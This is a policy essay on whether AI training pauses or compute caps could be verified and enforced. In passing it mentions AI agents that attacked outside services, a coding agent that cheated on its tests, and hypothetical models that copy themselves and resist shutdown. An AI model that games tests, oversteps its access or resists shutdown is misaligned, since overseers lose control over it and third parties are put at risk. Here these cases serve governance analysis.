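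Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as that baseline. In the formula, this multiplies K by 2.3 and raises the ceiling from 32 to about 74 without any new chips. Efficiency on the benchmark has doubled about every three months since December 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5 months. If that continued for a year under a hardware cap, experimenters would benefit as if they had 16 times as many chips.

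Self-improvement on a fixed supply of compute may not continue. Better choices can eliminate wasted experiments, but some ideas will still need a large test, and the gain on eight chosen problems may be greater than the gain across a whole research programme. The human standard, based on an average of three experts per problem, may also be lower than what the best researchers at a frontier company could achieve.

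The benchmark also supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognise which problems are worth solving. That ability is harder to score. Anthropic built a separate benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with its answers only about 77% of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another Anthropic test, set at difficult points in real research sessions. It reports that Claude's choice of next step was at least as good as the human researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Those decisions are closer to everyday research than a benchmark problem is, but the test didn't measure how much compute the better choices saved.

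## Is there a capability level past which a cap comes too late?

A cap restricts the training of new models. It does nothing about an existing model that can speed up AI research on the chips developers already have, or help someone carry out a devastating attack. Premise 3 assumes that no such model exists when the cap starts. Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines what happens if one does.

### Why a dangerous model is hard to contain

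Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it meets any one of four conditions:

1. It can directly cause catastrophic harm.
2. It can substantially help to develop a model that can.
3. Somebody could modify it to meet the first condition.
4. Somebody could modify it to meet the second.

A coding model that looks harmless would qualify if some further training could turn it into a capable AI researcher. Barnett defines the category this broadly because each of the other three kinds of model could lead to the first.

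He wants governments to prevent anyone from training such a model, because controlling it afterwards is much harder. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but the finished model can run on a few. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that the world had AI chips equivalent to about 11 to 17 million H100s at the end of 2025. Those chips could form at most 170 clusters of 100,000, which inspectors could plausibly visit, but they could also form 700,000 to a million clusters of 16.

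Deleting the model would solve the problem if the developer could prove that it had kept no copy. The weights of a leading open model (the numbers that training produces) take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Ordinary training also creates many copies, since developers run the model on many chips at once and save it repeatedly. Tamper-proof logs would not rule out a hidden copy, because somebody might recover the weights from signals that leak from the hardware, and the developer would be best placed to do so. A country that destroyed every copy of a dangerous model therefore could not convince its rivals that it had. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

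M(t), the ability of the strongest AI system anywhere, can therefore rise but can't dependably fall. A training cap may keep M(t) below the dangerous level D, but it can't lower it.

Once a dangerous model exists, a compute cap has to cover inference as well as training. Inspectors would need to detect forbidden work, such as designing weapons or doing AI research, or confirm that chips run only approved models. They would also need to monitor small clusters. MIRI's draft treaty exempts up to 16 H100s, which together have about 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model.

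How hard a model is to contain also depends on who has its weights. If only the developer has them, a government can monitor that developer, although copies may have got out before the monitoring began. If the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards. A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown would be harder still to contain. Barnett cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, that considers countermeasures as extreme as electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. He thinks even these might fail.

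### Why automated research may come first

Models that automate research could be the first to cross Barnett's line, because they can cross it just by helping to build something dangerous. Developers also have strong reasons to want these models, and the danger is less obvious than with a model that can design a weapon. Such models would weaken other restrictions too. Barnett notes that few people can advance the frontier, so a government could track those people and interview them about their work. Doing so would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research.

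Barnett considers the gap between training and inference especially important for these models, since they could improve algorithms through inference alone. But a few chips can run only a few AI researchers, with little compute left for experiments. Self-improvement fast enough to be dangerous would probably need a lot of hardware, which is easier to monitor. The gap matters more for dangers that require little inference. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token run on a simulated attack against a company network cost about $46 with one leading open model and $1.19 with another.

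### What governments could reverse

Barnett rates how hard it would be to undo each of 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI and longer thinking; training a dangerous model; releasing a dangerous model; releasing a model that can operate independently |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread across many small sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
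| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

The ratings are his own judgements, but they show where he thinks delay is most harmful. Three of the four reversible developments are political, while all five nearly irreversible ones concern knowledge or software, which people can copy. He also maps how the developments affect one another and identifies eight that could directly cause somebody to train a dangerous model. Two of the eight, states refusing inspection and the defeat of chip monitoring, are on the reversible list, so a temporary political failure could have a permanent result.

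### Does an unknown threshold justify acting now?

Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Researchers don't know what abilities a model will have before training it, how many untracked chips are too many, or how to measure whether a model could start a dangerous round of AI development by itself. Because governments might recognise the point of no return only after passing it, he concludes that they should act early.

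In 2026, in the weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had performed well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out its highest level of cyber risk. The model already existed by then, so a cap would have come too late to prevent it. Outsiders may learn of a model's capabilities even later than its developer does. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic revealed it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its most powerful released model at the time.

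One objection to the conclusion that governments should act early is that the same reasoning would justify a halt at any date. Nobody could locate the threshold in 2019 either, and perhaps nobody will be able to in 2035.

Suppose a government can halt AI development now or after one more generation of models. Let p be the chance that the next generation crosses the threshold, H the harm if it does, and B the benefit of having that generation. Halting now is better if

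p × H > B

Not knowing where the threshold lies shows that p is above zero, but not that it is large enough to justify a halt. It was surely much smaller in 2019, when language models struggled to write a coherent page. Someone who thought the threshold equally likely to fall at any of the next ten generations would put p at 10% for the first. If five generations then passed safely, p would be 20% for the sixth. The case for a halt would therefore get stronger over time, rather than apply equally at every date. But this calculation assumes we know the earlier generations were safe, and Barnett doubts that anyone could be sure.

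The best reply is that Barnett recommends preparations rather than an immediate halt. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor how chips are used, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and improve relations between the United States and China. These measures sacrifice far less than a halt would, so a much smaller p can justify them. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing transformative AI, similarly argues that institutions take a long time to build, so governments that wait for certainty may run out of time to prepare.

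That reply is a reason to make the preparations, but it doesn't settle when to use them. By Barnett's own account, a prepared government that waited for a clear warning could still act too late. His colleagues at MIRI go further and favour a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on government strategy calls for an "off switch" for AI development that humanity would then probably use. To justify using it, MIRI needs estimates of p and H, because uncertainty about where the threshold lies is not enough.

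### Cyberattacks

A model can be dangerous in one field and harmless in another, but Barnett writes of dangerous models as a single category. The evidence from 2026 and the potential damage both vary greatly between fields.

Models have advanced furthest in cyberattack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

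In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser. Human experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It could use up to 64 helper agents, which take little hardware to run by the standards of a frontier developer.

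Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical rating therefore depends partly on a judgement about how well protected a target has to be. OpenAI still treats catastrophic misuse as possible, and it designed its safeguards against scenarios that include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and the disruption of critical infrastructure.

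If OpenAI is right, Astra probably meets Barnett's first condition, and a training cap would come too late to prevent this ability. A cap might still prevent stronger versions. Cyber risk is also easier to reduce afterward than some other dangers, since developers can fix flaws once they know about them. After the tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it had found.

How long defenders have depends on when a model with abilities similar to Astra's becomes available to everyone. AISI found that the leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the newer gap held, an open model comparable to Astra would appear between January and April 2027.

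The test on a simulated company network shows how quickly an ability can spread. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, completed it in 1 of 10, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the US government's testing centre. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. TechInformed reported that Moonshot has since published the model's weights.

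Kimi K3 is still well short of Astra. The simulated network had no active defenders and had a route for the attacker deliberately built in. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, whereas the best models did so in 20 cases on average. AISI also cautions that the earlier gap doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large improvements closed models made from April onward. A cap starting now could therefore still help by delaying open models, even though it would be too late to stop Astra.

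Kimi K3's size is also a test of Barnett's claim that a dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each, slightly more than 16 H100s can hold. Users could compress the model further or keep part of it in slower memory, so the treaty's size limit on unmonitored clusters would be a weak barrier.

### Biological weapons

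In biology, developers distinguish between helping a novice make a known weapon and helping an expert create a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judges that the model can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

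OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra using four tests that required predictions about unpublished laboratory results or similar data. None of the tests involved making a weapon, and Astra scored below the danger level on all of them. It scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations change a protein's function, where OpenAI had provisionally set the danger level at 0.60. On predicting which engineered viral shells would assemble properly, it scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. These results give little sign that models are about to reach the higher level. But OpenAI acknowledges that the danger levels are difficult to set, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 experts.

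A mistake here could be harder to correct than one in cybersecurity, because people can't patch their immune systems and new vaccines take time to make and distribute. A cap would therefore be more useful before models cross this line, and by the developers' own assessments they haven't yet.

### Automated AI research

For AI research, the answer depends on how much automation counts as passing that level. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and, though uncertain, thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of 41 debugging problems from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. That result was below the level at which OpenAI would suspect "High" self-improvement capability, and OpenAI's "Critical" level is higher still.

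Barnett's second condition could be met well short of full automation. METR separately estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. If that counts as substantial help, existing models may already meet the condition. Barnett assumes they don't, since his plan would let people keep using them, but he doesn't say how much help is too much.

The measurements are also becoming less useful as models improve. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 claim that the risk from automated research was very low. By August, models scored too well on Anthropic's best task-based tests for the tests to tell them apart, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk low, but with less conviction.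 It also changed its thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons, as its *Risk Report* (2026) shows. Companies may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but revisions make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed it.

### Acting before the danger is evident

A training cap is most dependable before a dangerous model exists, because governments then need to watch only the large clusters that could produce one. Political support is likely to be weakest then, since people have seen little harm. A disaster might bring that support, but it might also involve an existing model, which a training cap can't remove.

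*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes a plan for leaders who act only after AI has caused substantial harm. After dealing with the immediate emergency, governments would strictly limit training compute, ban research that improves algorithms and, if existing models were dangerous, monitor or restrict their use and further training. Barnett and colleagues hope consumer computers could stay exempt, but say this would not be possible if sufficiently advanced models had spread widely or dangerous work needed very little compute.

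They also rated the technology such plans would need. Direct controls at data centres, which are well suited to stopping large training runs, faced no technical obstacle in 2025. No working prototypes existed for monitoring consumer computers, building models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes, or tying a model to particular hardware. Governments would need tools like these most after a dangerous model had spread.

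For cyberattacks, the point at which a cap would come too late may be only months away. For new biological weapons and fully automated research, a cap could still come in time, but governments would have to adopt it while the developers' own tests suggested that models had not yet reached that point.

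## Can a pause or cap be verified and enforced?

Premise 4 is that inspectors can check compliance. For a compute cap, they would have to find out where the world's AI chips are, who gets new ones, whether the chips are training models or running them, and how large each training run is. Barnett and colleagues graded the available methods in July 2025. "High" means no technical hurdle remains, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means nobody has a working prototype.

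| What inspectors need to know | Method | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Shipment records and data-centre inspections | High |
| | Moving chips into registered data centres | Medium |
| | Location checks built into chips | Low |
| Who gets new chips | Watching for new chip factories | High |
| | Inspecting existing factories | Medium |
| Whether chips are training or running models | Controls and measurements at the data centre | High |
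| | Chips designed only to run models | Medium |
| | Monitoring software | Low |
| How large each run is | Auditors inside the company | Medium |
| | Limits built into chips | Low |

The grades cover technology and leave out politics. Espionage gets a "high" too.

### Finding and counting the chips

A registry would list every AI chip when it leaves the factory and record each later sale or move. Sellers would check who their customers are, as banks do, and inspectors would compare the registry with the chips they find. Al Ramiah and colleagues base their proposed pause on records like these and on limits built into the chips, though they concede that some of the hardware changes are not ready to deploy.

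A lower cap leaves a wider margin below the dangerous level, but it requires a far more accurate registry. At a third of peak speed, about 96,000 H100s could reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. The world had the equivalent of 11 to 17 million H100s at the end of 2025, so if inspectors lost track of roughly one chip in 150, the missing chips could complete a forbidden run within a year. Reaching MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would take only 96 chips, or fewer than one in 100,000.

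Outsiders' estimates of compute are much too coarse to verify a pause or cap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that five leading developers use, each with a 90% interval, and the range for the world's total compute is about 6 million H100s wide. Chipmakers' sales records would narrow that range greatly, but inspectors would also have to trace chips that changed hands before a chip registry began.

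New chips are easier to track because only a few dozen advanced factories can make them. Barnett and colleagues suggest a moratorium on producing AI chips, which rival governments could verify independently by watching those factories from satellites and monitoring their electricity use. Inspectors would not need to determine how anyone uses a chip, but developers would keep all the chips they already have.

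### Working out what the chips are doing

A complete data centre shutdown is the easiest restriction to verify, because an inspector only needs to confirm that the site draws almost no electricity. But most proposals would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference while the chips are running.

Verifiers could measure a data centre's power use and network traffic from outside, or limit the connections between chips, since large training runs need chips to exchange data constantly. But the distinction between training a model and running it is less clear than it used to be. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for customers, so a chip can be running a model and contributing to its training at once.

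Newer methods try to check the work directly. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (August 2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot the firm is building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Devices on the network record what passes in and out, and a checker later repeats some of the work to see whether the results match the developer's account. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site on H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks the verification methods, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The people building these systems wrote the description, which gives no results. A rack also holds only dozens of chips, while a frontier cluster can hold more than 100,000.

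To measure the size of a training run, inspectors have to add up computation over time and across sites, and they may have very little time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need almost a year to perform 10²⁷ FLOP but only about eight and a half hours to perform 10²⁴. Occasional visits might be enough to enforce a cap at the higher level, but enforcing one at the lower level requires continuous monitoring or a rule against clusters that large.

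Even accurate compute totals may not satisfy a suspicious government. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification between hostile states, argues that a model's total training FLOP, or a developer's split between training and inference, reveals little about whether the developer is following more detailed rules. The essay calls for evidence about individual computing jobs, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

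### Publishing where the compute goes

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. Larsen and Dean have turned this idea into a procedure that they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used and who ran it. Depending on the job, the log also covers the model, the data and whether the output feeds into training.
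2. AI systems and people classify each job according to whether it helps to make AI more capable.
3. The company weights the hours by type of chip and converts them to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. It also estimates how much compute sat idle.
4. It publishes the share of compute that went to each use.
5. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% to serve customers, 4% to run classifiers that detect misuse and 4% for other research, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% goes to customer work that feeds back into training, which a cap on capability research would also have to count.

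The second step is the most open to dispute. Research into why a coding agent cheats on its tests, for example, could make the agent both safer and better at coding. Larsen and Dean would count this as capability research, because they include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. But nearly any study of how a model works might help somebody improve it. Larsen and Dean admit there are many edge cases, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with compute that isn't counted as capability research. To check that condition, an auditor would have to make much the same judgement about which work improves capabilities.

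The error could be large. In a second example, the company has cut capability research to 19% and raised other research to 11%. If half of that other research improved capabilities, the true figure would be 24.5%, nearly 30% higher than the company reported.

The weighting is also debatable. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it better at serving large models. A company could reasonably weight chips by arithmetic speed or by how well they serve large models, and its published shares would depend on which it chose.

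The AI Futures Project's proposed rule that companies publish the code and results of their safety research would remove some of the need to classify research as safety or capability work. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. The project would start by requiring companies to reserve a small share of their compute for safety research, such as 5%, and raise it to perhaps 25% if the rule worked. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to their strongest models.

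### Putting inspectors inside the companies

Amodei's embedded evaluators would work inside a company, as bank supervisors sometimes do. They could look at training methods, talk to researchers and judge what a project was for, which a table of percentages doesn't show. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

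METR published its first findings in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

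Outsiders therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. A compute disclosure would be cruder, but anyone could compare it with last year's figures or a competitor's. Disclosure and evaluation would work best together, because auditors of the disclosure need access to a company's internal records and evaluators need reliable compute figures.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have physical access and could read internal messages, code and records of compute use. They could also question employees and have AI systems search the records for violations. The article argues that companies already keep most of the necessary logs, so a slowdown wouldn't have to wait for new verification technology.

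That is probably right about inspecting a cooperative company, but the inspectors would learn the company's secrets. The article argues that this would change little because governments can already steal most AI companies' secrets. But stealing them is uncertain and takes effort, whereas this arrangement would hand them over. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep it from competitors, and here a competitor's government would read the unredacted version. Inspectors would also take home the better methods they saw, which would shorten the useful life of a cap.

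### What inspectors could miss

All of this works only at sites that inspectors know about. A government with untracked chips could run a secret programme, and it could do more than a company to keep it secret. Training spread over many sites would also be harder to notice, because each site would look more like ordinary computing. Other states would have to rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, electricity data and gaps in the chip registry. These would make a very large secret project risky to attempt, but they offer much less protection against a small one.

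A cap also needs enforcement, because detecting a violation doesn't stop it. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to taxation. A licensing rule could keep chips from developers who lack permission, much as employers withhold some taxes from wages. Authorities could also seize chips after discovering a violation, just as they fine people for unpaid taxes. Both approaches could work inside a country whose government supports the cap.

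The options for enforcement against another government are worse. AI Frontiers suggests that if a government refused inspections, the United States or China could respond with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Barnett and colleagues describe a strategy, by Dan Hendrycks and others, that relies on threats of sabotage. Such threats might deter cheating, but a government would need strong evidence before carrying one out, and a false alarm could start the conflict that the agreement was meant to prevent.

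### Why a long cap needs limits on research

Developers can find many better methods with little hardware, and each one makes inspection harder by reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model. If that requirement falls 10× a year, a registry that could safely miss 96,000 H100s at the start could miss only 96 after three years. At 3× a year, the same change takes a little over six years. Regulators can ignore this problem for a one-year cap that starts with a reasonable margin, but not for a ten-year cap, unless progress under the cap turns out to be very slow.

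Barnett and colleagues list several ways to restrict research. They rate tracking leading researchers and requiring developers to make AI models refuse to help with AI research as "high" for readiness. They rate banning particular lines of research and monitoring researchers' computers as "medium", partly because somebody would have to define what the ban covers.

The ban's drawbacks would depend largely on that definition. A ban broad enough to cover faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which take almost no FLOP to develop, would restrict ordinary programming and block improvements that make existing AI cheaper to run. A narrower ban would miss these faster methods. Safety researchers would also lose some freedom to experiment, even though the pause is meant to give them time.

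The harm to civil liberties is harder to measure. While the cap lasted, a government would have to monitor scientists who had broken no law, including some at universities, and know what they were working on as well as how many chips they had. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures represent a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development", but argue that regulating dangerous AI after somebody has built it would require even more invasive measures. This is a fair argument for starting early, but it assumes that the danger is coming, and people who doubt that would see no benefit in the surveillance.

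### The comparison with arms control

Supporters of verification often point to the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. Under START, signed in 1991, and its successor New START, each side let the other's inspectors visit its bases and count warheads. AI Frontiers notes that inspections continued for more than two decades, even as the Soviet Union collapsed. Rivals can accept inspectors without trusting each other if each gains more from seeing the other's weapons than it loses by showing its own.

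In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this technical groundwork with helping arms control agreements progress, and Amodo cites it as a model for AI. The precedent supports joint work on verification before anyone has agreed on a limit.

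Inspections under these treaties can also end. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine.

A cap on hardware is the closest equivalent to START, because inspectors can count chips as they count missiles. Limits on training resemble it much less. A warhead has one purpose, but chips that serve customers can be used to train a model later the same day. Model weights, unlike warheads, can be copied onto a portable drive, and an inspector who examines a training run could learn how to build a better model. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, which was enough because arsenals change slowly, but a run that violates a low compute cap could begin and end between two visits.

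The treaties could also tolerate small errors in verification. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so a few hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance. A compute cap fails as a safety constraint if one developer anywhere trains one dangerous model. Inspections good enough for arms control could therefore be far too weak for a cap.

### Talks between the United States and China

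At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). The White House called the November talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xi Jinping urged safeguards, while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026).

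Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how that would work.

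A pause or cap may be one of the hardest promises to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) found that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles, because inspectors would need access to some of a military's most sensitive equipment. Harack is more hopeful about other kinds of agreement, and thinks research now could make later ones cheaper and less of a security risk.

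The announced terms include no inspections, chip counts or limits on compute. IFP recommends that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China, which would give the prototype builders a clearer idea of which claims to test. Chips are an awkward place to start because the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and a complete Chinese declaration might have to include chips that buyers obtained despite such restrictions.

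## What does a pause gain, and what happens when it ends?

Premise 5 requires governments to keep a limit in place long enough to be useful. How long that is depends on what people would do with the time and what developers could do once the limit ended.

### What the time is for

Amodei rejects the idea of a pause in 2023 but wants to slow down now, because he thinks only recent models can teach researchers much. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

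People who wanted the earlier pause can reply that much of the work didn't need strong models. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that independent experts would audit. Three years later, Amodei was still proposing common standards and outside evaluators. Setting up chip registries and training inspectors also takes years, and both would be further along if somebody had started then. This is a good answer to how a pause could be used, but a weaker case for stopping training, since governments could have done all of it while developers carried on. Supporters of the pause have to argue that nobody builds such institutions while developers are racing, and the slow progress since 2023 gives that argument some support.

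Waiting for the best moment is also risky. The AI Futures Project points out that a government planning to slow AI later may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached one milestone when it passes a more dangerous one. An early, moderate slowdown would give officials practice.

How long a pause must last to be useful depends partly on who does the alignment research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) wants AI systems to do much of it, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. (He works at Anthropic but writes for himself.) Such a pause could be useful within a few years, but researchers would still need capable models and plenty of inference compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think today's researchers aren't clever enough to solve the problem, and would first use the time to enhance human intelligence.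 Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains.

### What builds up while training is limited

Suppose governments cap the size of training runs for two years but let developers keep buying chips and testing ideas. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so if chip purchases kept pace, developers could train with 25 times as much compute when the cap ended. If methods had also improved threefold a year, effective compute could jump 225-fold. In this full form of the overhang, two years of progress would arrive almost at once. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how time horizon responds to compute implies that the first new models would have a time horizon about 12 times as long as the last ones.

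AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that such a jump follows only if either the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if progress can then catch up with where it would have been without the limit.

Developers are unlikely to catch up fully after a pause. They learn from each training run how to do the next, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the company did one of 10²⁷ the year before. Better models also speed up research, attract staff and bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. A pause weakens all of these effects. AI Impacts thinks the likely outcome is between full catch-up and resuming at the old rate, but doesn't know where.

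A pause could end suddenly if the law behind it expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it in alarm at a foreign rival's progress. AI Impacts therefore advises governments to decide in advance what will follow a compute ceiling, such as gradually raising the limit or requiring safety audits of each large training run. A cap on hardware keeps chips from accumulating, so developers would have fewer chips to exploit when the limit ends than they would after a cap on the size of training runs.

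The problem grows the longer the agreement lasts. The AI Futures Project warns that an international deal could leave much compute unused for AI development, and that a very fast takeoff could follow if the deal collapsed. Its longer plan, *AI 2040*, proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" for this reason. Carlsmith mentions the related idea of building approved data centres where other parties could attack them if the agreement broke down. That might deter a government from breaking the agreement, but it would also give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis.

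### The case that a pause would backfire

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) gives overhang as one of three reasons to expect a pause to make catastrophe more likely.

The first is worse alignment research. People improve complex systems by testing them and correcting faults, and a pause would limit researchers to testing models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose calls the years before GPT-3 a kind of natural pause. Researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on, and they produced theories that Belrose considers useless or misleading.

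That comparison doesn't fit a pause today well, because researchers would still have the strongest existing models. Belrose also thought GPT-4 was so well aligned that it was hard to imagine much improvement. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside services in July 2026 show that current models still have plenty of faults to correct. If safety research needs capable models, as Belrose and Amodei both think, that was a reason not to pause in 2023 but is a reason to pause now.

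Belrose also argues that alignment and capability research are almost inseparable, so a ban on one would hinder the other, and this part of the argument has held up better. If officials had to check whether each safety project also advanced capabilities before approving it, they could slow the work that the pause was meant to help. The compute disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose raise the same problem of classifying research.

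Belrose's second reason is a faster takeoff. The computing power that a given sum buys doubles about every 2.5 years, which makes AI systems 16 times as fast after a decade even if software does not improve. Belrose doubts that politicians would lift a pause gradually, and expects the question to become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research. Better chips contribute little over a short pause, though. At Belrose's rate, they would multiply computing power by about 1.7 in two years, so most of the 25-fold growth in the example above would have to come from buying more chips or running them for longer. A government could limit those purchases without stopping hardware research.

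The third reason is that work would move underground or abroad. Illegal laboratories could rent chips remotely in countries without a pause, the least careful researchers would join developers there, and other governments would invest heavily to get ahead. Carlsmith is more hopeful about enforcement at home, since a government that seriously enforces a ban on research usually deters most of that research. Neither he nor Belrose has an easy way to deal with a foreign government that wants the research to continue.

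Belrose would oppose even a successful global pause, because the authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is similar. Within a country, a regulator can approve AI systems without controlling any, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building them. Between countries there is no neutral regulator, so enforcement might fall to a dominant state with the most powerful AI. This objection to enforcement applies mainly to long global limits and has little force against one company slowing down or ordinary national regulation.

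A pause might also never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI) argues that some moratoriums are soon lifted, like the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, while others become indefinite bans. He thinks an indefinite pause on AI would be much worse than a brief one, and probably harmful overall. MIRI, by contrast, would accept a halt lasting decades if alignment took that long.

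### What a year of safety research might buy

Most of these arguments depend on how much safety a year of delay buys, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, starts from a guess and works out what follows. Gan, an economist, models a frontier company from the point when AI fully automates coding until it surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The danger at any moment is

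hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Hazard is the monthly rate at which an irreversible loss of human control occurs, and it has two parts. The first, which Gan calls state hazard, is h, the danger of having the current model in use. The second, step hazard, is the danger the company creates by advancing to stronger models. It equals k × v, where k is the danger created per unit of capability gained and v is the speed at which capability rises. The stock of safety knowledge, S, lowers both parts together, and adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard.

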